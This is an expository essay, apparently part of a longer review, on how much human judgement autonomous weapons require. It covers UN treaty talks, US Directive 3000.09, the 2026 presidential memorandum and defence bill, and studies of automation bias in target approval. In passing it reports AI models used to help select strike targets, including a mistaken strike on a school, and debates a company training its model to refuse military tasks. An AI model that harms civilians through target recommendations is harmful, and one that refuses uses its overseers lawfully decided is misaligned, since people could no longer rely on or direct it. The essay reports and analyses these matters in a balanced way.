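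On this view, the override to fire makes matters worse, because two people must agree before the robot may break a rule, but nobody has to approve each killing within the rules. The override to stop is more acceptable because it allows an operator to show mercy, but it only lets the operator veto an attack and does not require anyone to approve one.

Supporters of this view want states to prohibit weapons that select and attack human targets without human approval. A ban also avoids relying on rules that an army could quickly rewrite and other governments could not inspect. But an approval requirement has the same weakness, because a software change may be enough to remove it from a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want a treaty to include transparency and verification.

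Arkin replies that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths if robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. He has preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban, so that armies could use such robots only after showing that the robots perform well enough. He answers the complaint about compassion by saying that a robot need only obey the law. A robot that did so would spare prisoners and the wounded, but it could still shoot the man holding up his trousers, because no law protected him.

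Better evidence would settle only part of this dispute. If tests showed that robots broke the law more often than soldiers, Arkin would have no case for using them. But Shany and Shereshevsky would still object if robots broke it less often, because they have already granted him that point.

### Approval given in advance

Devitt proposes a middle way for weapons that act too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay alert. A commander would approve the weapon's actions beforehand in a written "advance control directive". This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

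Before signing, the commander studies the weapon, takes expert advice and practises with it in simulation. Engineers would slow down a simulated defence against missiles so that the commander could work through each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol. The commander needs to understand how the system reaches decisions and when it halts, and be able to think in probabilities. Devitt argues that a commander given only partial information could not properly be responsible for the result, just as a patient's directive may be invalid if doctors misled the patient.

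The directive then covers a set period in which people cannot intervene. It sets out what the system may and must not do, and it should also deal with failures to act. For example, Devitt asks whether an unmanned vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat. Her method does not set the legal limits for any particular weapon. For a lethal mission, a commander would presumably also have to specify the area, the permitted targets, the acceptable civilian harm and the conditions for calling off the attack.

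Arkin's responsibility advisor already includes a similar step, in which an operator accepts each obligation before a mission. Devitt would require far more preparation, which makes the person signing more likely to understand the consequences.

Devitt admits that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much evidence suggests that they do not improve the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and patients and doctors struggle to foresee the choices that will arise. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that commanders can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for, and that a machine will not depart from the agreement.

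That reliability troubles Shany and Shereshevsky because a weapon that cannot depart from its instructions cannot spare anyone those instructions do not exempt. The medical comparison also fails on consent, because a commander signs for strangers rather than for his or her own body, as a patient does.

Whether a directive counts as approving each action depends on how specific it is. If it names one bridge and one hour, the commander has approved that attack, provided that someone or something checks that the bridge still has no civilians on it. If it authorises attacks on any missile launcher in a valley for two days, the commander has approved a policy and the software will choose the targets, which is level 5 on Sharkey's scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly criticise a Dutch approach that places human control at the planning stage. They say it is of little use for targets that turn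 up during a mission, and especially troubling where civilians are present.

Devitt's title refers to human command instead of control. The difference matters because a directive could establish who is responsible for a weapon, but it would not mean that a person had decided on each death.

### What the Red Cross wants

According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that select human targets and apply force to them. It also called for effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and switch a weapon off in time.

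The ICRC is therefore strict about attacks on people but does not clearly demand approval for every attack on an object. It could accept a supervised gun that shoots down rockets, but not an autonomous sentry gun that shoots at people. This distinction would close the gap in Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive weapons.

### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

Governments have negotiated mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, which chaired the group, developed a draft from 2024. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using that work as a basis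 for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

That month the group agreed on a text. The Dutch government called the agreement a breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), but the journalist Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, called the result heavily watered down. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that in October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, and that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

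The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol, but the United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The wording of the mandate weakened as the majority tried to win both countries over. The table follows Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

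| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

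States adopted the last version. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The group may now draft an instrument and not just its elements, which is some progress. But the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions, and either Russia or the United States can still block a binding text.

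The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days after the conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric took the issue to the UN Security Council. According to the title of her statement (ICRC, 2026), no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. These states may not all want the same rule. A news summary quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the proposed ban as covering weapons that kill "without a human giving the final order to fire". That would amount to requiring human approval, whereas a treaty that called only for meaningful human control might let some states comply by giving a person a veto.

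Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could then agree on a treaty without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless that country joined.

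## The view that supervision and the power to stop are enough

The United States preferred voluntary rules at the November 2026 conference, and its policy does not require a person to approve every lethal action. American forces may let some weapons choose and attack targets while a person supervises and can stop them. Supporters of this policy think people can exercise enough judgement by testing a weapon thoroughly, limiting where and when it may attack, and stepping in when something goes wrong.

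### Why a veto might be enough

A warship's crew may have only seconds to respond when several missiles appear over the horizon at once. If an operator has to approve every shot, the crew could die before they can fire enough of them. The missiles are unmanned and the sky around them may be empty, so waiting for approval would protect few people and endanger the whole ship. Even Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want human approval by default, make an exception for this kind of defence.

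Supervision may also make better use of an operator's attention. Someone who has to approve twenty shots in a minute has three seconds for each, whether the target is plainly a missile or might be an airliner. A supervisor can leave nineteen clear cases to the software and spend the minute on the doubtful one. But this works only if the display shows which case is doubtful and the supervisor is still alert after hours when nothing has happened.

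Another argument is that a weapon that needs approval would be of little use when an enemy jams its radio link. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, autonomous weapons could operate where communications are too poor for traditional systems. But jamming also keeps a supervisor from stopping the weapon, so this is an argument for weapons that nobody supervises. If the weapon stopped attacking whenever it lost contact, it would be no more useful under jamming than one that waits for approval.

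Without a communications link, the only human judgement is what people exercised before launch. The Congressional Research Service explains that American policy takes judgement over the use of force to cover decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy military radar transmitters in a ten-mile square of sea within the next half hour. Engineers have tested it against the radars on fishing boats, lawyers have reviewed the design, and the commander has checked that no merchant ships are due. All of them had more time to think than an operator glancing at a screen. Their judgement becomes less reliable as the search area and the time allowed increase, and defence officials gave much the same reason for not fielding the LOCAAS.

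The US government also argued in 2018 that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Like Arkin's similar claim for the ethical governor, this is about what such weapons could do.

### Command by negation in ship and air defences

The phrase "command by negation" comes from the US Navy, where subordinate commanders may act on standing orders unless a superior forbids it. A defensive weapon in automatic mode can similarly fire unless an operator stops it. Three well-known systems can operate with automatic mode on or off.

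| System | When it waits for approval | When it operates automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles | Software tracks and ranks the threats, and an operator orders each launch | The ship fires at anything that meets conditions the crew entered earlier |
| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles | The gun finds and tracks the target, and an operator gives the command to fire | The gun searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target |
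| Patriot, a ground-based missile system | An operator launches each interceptor | The system launches at whatever it has classed as a threat |

On an Aegis ship, automatic operation works roughly like this:

1. The captain decides what to treat as a threat, for example anything that is flying fast and low towards the ship.
2. The crew enters these conditions and activates them.
3. The radar picks up an object, and the software compares its speed, height and course with the conditions.
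4. If the object meets them, the ship fires unless an operator intervenes.
5. An operator who no longer trusts the automatic mode can switch it off, and every launch then needs an order again.

People make the most important decisions in the first two steps. A captain might leave the automatic mode off in a peacetime strait full of airliners and switch it on when an enemy is about to attack. If the conditions are too broad, a friendly aircraft returning low and fast will meet them, and an operator may have only a few seconds to recognise it.

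Missile defence is about the strongest case for this view. The targets are fast and fairly distinctive, they rarely have anyone aboard, and delay could kill the people the system protects. None of this holds for a drone that looks for armed men in a village. Its targets resemble the people around them, and its operator can often safely wait a minute.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The central rule of the revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

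The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer sends it after one column of tanks on a certain road, but it is an autonomous weapon system if the officer sends it to find any tank of a given model in the valley.

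Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that an operator can intervene and end an attack before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator must be able to limit the damage, but may not be able to prevent the first wrong shot.

The Department requires realistic testing of all these weapons against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, break off, or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Under the Department's AI principles, people must also be able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. These rules do not require a supervisor to watch each attack as it happens.

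The Department also accepts some risk of attacking unintended targets. It wants to reduce such attacks to an "acceptable" level while still achieving the mission, and it notes that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Never firing would prevent a defensive system from shooting down an airliner by mistake, but also from protecting anyone.

### The senior review and its exemptions

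Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

The officials check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that its design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before the weapon enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially. If the officials approved a weapon for the open ocean, for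 instance, the Navy might need another review before using it in a strait crowded with fishing boats.

The Department exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review.

| Exempt weapons | Condition |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | They have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously |
| Supervised defences of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them | They attack only materiel, and only to stop attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle one by one |
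| Supervised defences of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | They attack only materiel |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming | They act only against materiel |

"Materiel" means military equipment, so an autonomous sentry gun that shoots at people needs the senior review even if a supervisor is watching. This rule is stricter than Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive weapons. But a crewed aircraft is also materiel, and an exempt system can kill its crew, as Patriot batteries did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

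The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Department to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In the review, officials judge a type of weapon and how forces plan to use it, rather than approving a particular attack. They may reject a design that would endanger civilians in most towns, but they cannot know who will be in a particular street two years later. They also have no list of forbidden designs to apply. When the Department released the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, the official whose office handled it, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. He called the revision "not a major policy change".

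### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An operator who approves each target exercises human judgement, and so does a commander who approves only a search area. The directive does not specify which a given weapon needs.

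The US government answered this complaint in a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. The paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

This is a good reason to treat a gun that shoots down missiles differently from a drone over a town, but a weaker reason to leave the levels unwritten. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels are flexible too, but states would agree on them in writing, whereas in the American system the reviewing officials decide. The Department has not publicly confirmed whether it is developing lethal autonomous weapons, so outsiders have little chance to learn what the officials consider appropriate.

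In June 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official gave a much firmer assurance in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official said the military keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop in the usual sense of the term. The official may have meant that a person always decides to send the weapon, or may have been describing current practice, which the military could change without changing the directive.

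### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urged the armed forces in a memorandum to become "AI-first". An order that month called for the military to be free to put the AI it buys to "any lawful use". Suppliers would then be unable to forbid lawful uses. The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

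Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to drop its limits on using them in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not accept the refusal. The dispute reached a crisis in February and led to a legal battle.

Part of the difficulty was the wording. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions. Under the directive's definition, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system, even though a supervisor can stop it. Others might use "fully autonomous" only for a weapon that nobody supervises. A contract that banned fully autonomous weapons without defining them would leave the company and the military to argue later about whether the ban covered the Phalanx.

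Such a limit also leaves out much military work. Troops used AI models, including Claude, to analyse data and identify likely targets in the war with Iran, and NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. This use drew scrutiny after American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their reportedly outdated data labelled as a military facility. Mistakes by software that only recommends targets can also kill people, but Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software because it is not a weapon system.

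### Whether a company should hold a veto

A company can restrict military use of its AI by forbidding certain uses in the contract, although it may never find out about a breach. It can also train the model to refuse certain tasks, which makes the model a little like an ethical governor whose rules the company wrote. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can also cut off access, perhaps during a war.

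Such a check could be useful because the engineers who built a model may know better than its users how often it fails, and a commander in a hurry cannot rewrite the company's rules. But a company answers to its owners, not to voters. It may not know about the secret intelligence behind an operation, and it could leave soldiers without a system that protects them. An enemy who broke into its computers might also use the same control.

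These objections apply mainly to a company that can switch a system off during an operation. They are weaker against a limit that both sides agree on before the sale, because the military knows about it and can buy a different product. The company would still influence which weapons the military could build, especially if few suppliers had good enough models, but it would not be deciding during an operation whether a ship could defend itself.

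### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also ensure that none can prevent the use of such a system, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

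It is unclear whether the condition about knowledge and approval applies to every item in the list or only to changes. If it applies to every item, a company could keep a safeguard that officials approved when they bought the system. If it applies only to changes, even an approved switch-off control might break the rule. The clause most clearly rules out a company's power to cut off a system that the government is using and wants to keep using. It is less clear how the clause applies to a model that has refused certain tasks since delivery.

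As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as current operations or testing. Nguyen and Horowitz report in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely see this clause as a response to the legal battle with Anthropic.

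The government itself keeps the power to stop a system. The White House wants military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when necessary. A system whose supervisor has a veto would meet that definition. Its memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how their organisations use AI, but does not require anyone to approve individual attacks.

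The memorandum also gave the Secretary of Defense, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The White House asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" but did not say whether to loosen or tighten the rules on human judgement. It called for both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, said the memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

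### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He wanted answers to six questions by 26 June. They asked how the Department would:

- prevent autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets, from causing attacks on American troops
- assess whether adversaries might use accidents with these weapons to turn allies against hosting American forces
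- balance fast adoption against the risk that an enemy would manipulate the weapons
- protect civilians in the countries where the weapons operate
- keep allies informed about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory
- staff the work of preventing and responding to civilian harm

The second question rests on an argument that could appeal to people who care more about military strength than machine ethics. If an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, the ally's government might close bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would therefore have a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into making that mistake. A supervisor could stop such an attack only by recognising the trick in time.

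The following week Gallego told NOTUS that he had not received a reply, though his deadline had not passed. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, which commanders have good reasons to want. But a reliable weapon can still leave people with little say over whom it attacks, and Horowitz suggested that Congress pass a law making people central to decisions about force.

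The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. There appears to be no public report that the Department has issued a new directive, or of what one would contain, but one may still exist. The law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but that notice may not be made public.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could settle some of these questions through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year. In May a House subcommittee proposed ordering the Department to revise Directive 3000.09. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the new policy would set requirements for approval, testing and human involvement, depending on the risk. It would also cover AI that recommends or strongly influences decisions about force, which the 2023 directive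 leaves out.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on 10 June and put more of the rules into the bill itself. The Arms Control Association reported that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. But the committee also tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specifically.

| Question | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's text (June 2026) |
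|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each attack? | No | No, but AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |
| Must people be able to stop the weapon? | Operators need procedures for switching functions off | Systems must allow supervision and include ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that permit manual control |
| What records must exist? | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology | The system must keep the data and logic behind its choice of targets |
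| What happens after a failure? | The Department monitors weapons in service | The Department also records failures and near misses in a central repository |
| Who can change the rule? | The Department | Congress, if the text becomes law |

The record of target choices could show investigators whether the system had misled its operators, a question the 2009 override log left open. The rule on intervention goes further than the directive. Read strictly, it might exclude a weapon that nobody can contact after launch, though the Department could argue that a weapon that shuts itself down has a way to terminate. The committee did not define how quickly an operator must be able to intervene, and a stop button that takes ten seconds to work cannot prevent a mistake that takes four.

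The committee also adopted language from Senator Mark Kelly requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to fears about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Kelly's wording may help to establish who answers for an attack, but a commander can be responsible for a weapon's actions without having decided on any particular one, as under Devitt's advance directives. NOTUS notes that the bill would require human judgement in planning attacks without explaining what that judgement would look like.

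The committee would require a human decision only for nuclear weapons. Its ban covers launch and detonation but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit in a separate bill. A president could therefore make the final decision using a list of targets that software had drawn up.

The Senate bill then stalled. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 in favour of moving towards debate on it, short of the 60 votes the motion needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

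A later version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. Its first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing, include sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy in uncrewed ships, but none of their section headings mentions human judgement over force or nuclear launch. The Senate committee's rules may still have survived, because they could be in a later title, as the House subcommittee's proposal was in May. If the committee's wording did survive and becomes law, people will have to be able to stop an autonomous weapon, but only a nuclear launch or detonation will need a human decision every time.

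## Whether a human approver catches the machine's mistakes

Human approval and a human veto both depend on a person noticing when a weapon is about to attack the wrong target. Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, makes this less likely. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. An approver needs to avoid both errors, and experiments give some idea of how often people do.

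### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learned which features to look for and practised on five aircraft with feedback. They then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, a supposed teammate recommended an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its recommendation was right.

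Participants switched answers in 23% of the cases when they had the chance. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none.

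Some switches were correct, since the advice was right about half the time. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. The experiment is better evidence of who relies on a machine than of how many wrong attacks they would approve.

### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison concentrates on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The civilians switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of the rounds with AI advice, and the cadets in 3.9%. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 18.2% for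 the civilians and 8.3%, or about one in twelve, for the cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. Cadets were also more sensitive to how well tested the adviser was, switching nearly twice as often for one that had finished its testing. But the cadets were also all American, took the test three years later, and got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but could not isolate the effect of a West Point education.

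The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. A supervisor with a veto has to avoid omissions above all, because the weapon will fire unless they notice a problem the software missed.

The cadets also had not spent months using a system that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. As a weapon's software improves, its operator may therefore become less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

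Dratsch and colleagues showed that experts can form such trust quickly. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
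|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These radiologists had the scan in front of them and were doing their ordinary job. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms, a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept from a real product, so the study shows how experts respond to wrong advice but not how often they would receive it.

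### Simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested people who could do little to check the machine's advice. Participants saw eight images, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

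| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have done better to ignore the robot. Its appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen, and in the second experiment people still reversed 65.1% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box.

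Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given those beliefs, it was sensible to defer to the robot, so carelessness alone does not explain their behaviour. But they had no evidence that the robot was any good, and they had been warned in its introduction that it could be wrong.

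Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real target identification, and their participants were not soldiers. The results still suggest why the cadets did better. In the easier aircraft rounds, cadets could compare the picture with a guide, while participants in the drone task had to rely on memory because the symbol had disappeared. An operator who sees only the software's label for a distant vehicle is closer to the position of the drone-task participants.

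### Advice about sacrificing civilians

An adviser can also influence decisions about how much harm to accept in an attack. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American cadets who spent three months of a military course with an adviser that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

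After the cadets had answered, the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, at almost the same rate whether the adviser was a robot or a human. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

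The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study did not measure whether cadets caught the machine's mistakes. It also lacked a group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they had to answer twice. The result still matters for proportionality, because if operators take their view of acceptable civilian deaths from the software, they are not judging its advice independently.

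In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The AI's behaviour influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI. Requiring human approval may therefore not make operators feel as responsible as its supporters hope.

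### Measuring what the approver adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to what a system does. They call this contribution causal responsibility, which is different from blame. Suppose software classifies each object as a target or not, and an operator then decides whether to attack. The operator's share of responsibility is

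Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, attack or no attack, and Y is the software's classification. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and Σ means adding up the results for all the outcomes. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the software's classification is known. The operator's share is 0 if the classification always determines the outcome, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the classification gives no information about the outcome.

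As an example, suppose the software classes 20% of objects as targets, and the operator never attacks anything else. The table compares three operators.

| How the operator treats the proposed targets | Objects attacked | H(Z \| Y) | H(Z) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every one | 20% | 0 | 0.722 | 0% |
| Refuses one in twenty | 19% | 0.057 | 0.701 | 8% |
| Tosses a coin for each | 10% | 0.200 | 0.469 | 43% |

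For the operator who refuses one in twenty, the outcome is certain for the 80% of objects that the software rejects. For the other 20%, a 95% chance of approval leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty. Multiplying 0.286 by 0.2 gives 0.057 bits, which is about 8% of the total of 0.701.

An operator who approves every attack the software proposes satisfies a rule requiring human approval, but the same attacks would happen if the software fired by itself. An army could use its own records to calculate whether its approvers changed which attacks happened.

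The coin-tosser's score shows the measure's main limitation, that it captures influence rather than good judgement. An operator who correctly refuses one attack in twenty scores far lower than someone who decides at random. A low score can also mean that the software makes few mistakes. The score is therefore useful only alongside a count of the mistakes the operator stopped and the good decisions they overruled.

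Douer and Meyer also work out what a perfectly rational operator would do. The operator's share then depends mainly on how well the operator and the software can each tell targets from other objects. When the two are equally good at this, the share is roughly between 40% and 80%. It falls below 20% when the software is more than twice as good, and close to zero when it is more than three times as good. The share can also rise if the operator weighs mistakes very differently from the software's designers, for example by treating a civilian's death as much worse than a missed target, because the operator then has reason to trust the software's recommendations less.

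These calculations assume that the operator knows exactly how good the software is and has separate information about the target. They also leave out time, so approval and a veto can receive the same score even though a veto is worthless if the operator has no time to use it. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". In their analysis, people contribute most when they have information the machine lacks or are better at choosing what to do.

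### What happened in the field

Real attacks show how people behave when lives are at stake, and experiments cannot reproduce those stakes. But investigators study disasters, and nobody systematically counts the mistaken attacks that an approver stopped, so real cases can show how approval fails but not how often it does.

In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemies. An error by an automated decision aid began the chain of events, and the usual practice of relying on automatic settings helped it continue. According to a British Ministry of Defence summary, the Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for an anti-radar missile, had about a minute to decide, and had received training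 that did not focus on identifying false alarms. Better training or another source of information might have helped the crew catch the error, but an instruction to be more careful would probably not have been enough.

The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown was mainly a human failure. Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes it in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on an American radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but the controller on board who was talking to the fighters did not know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors. The case shows that trained people can misidentify a target and that their colleagues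 can fail to stop them, though it did not involve automation bias because no software chose the target.

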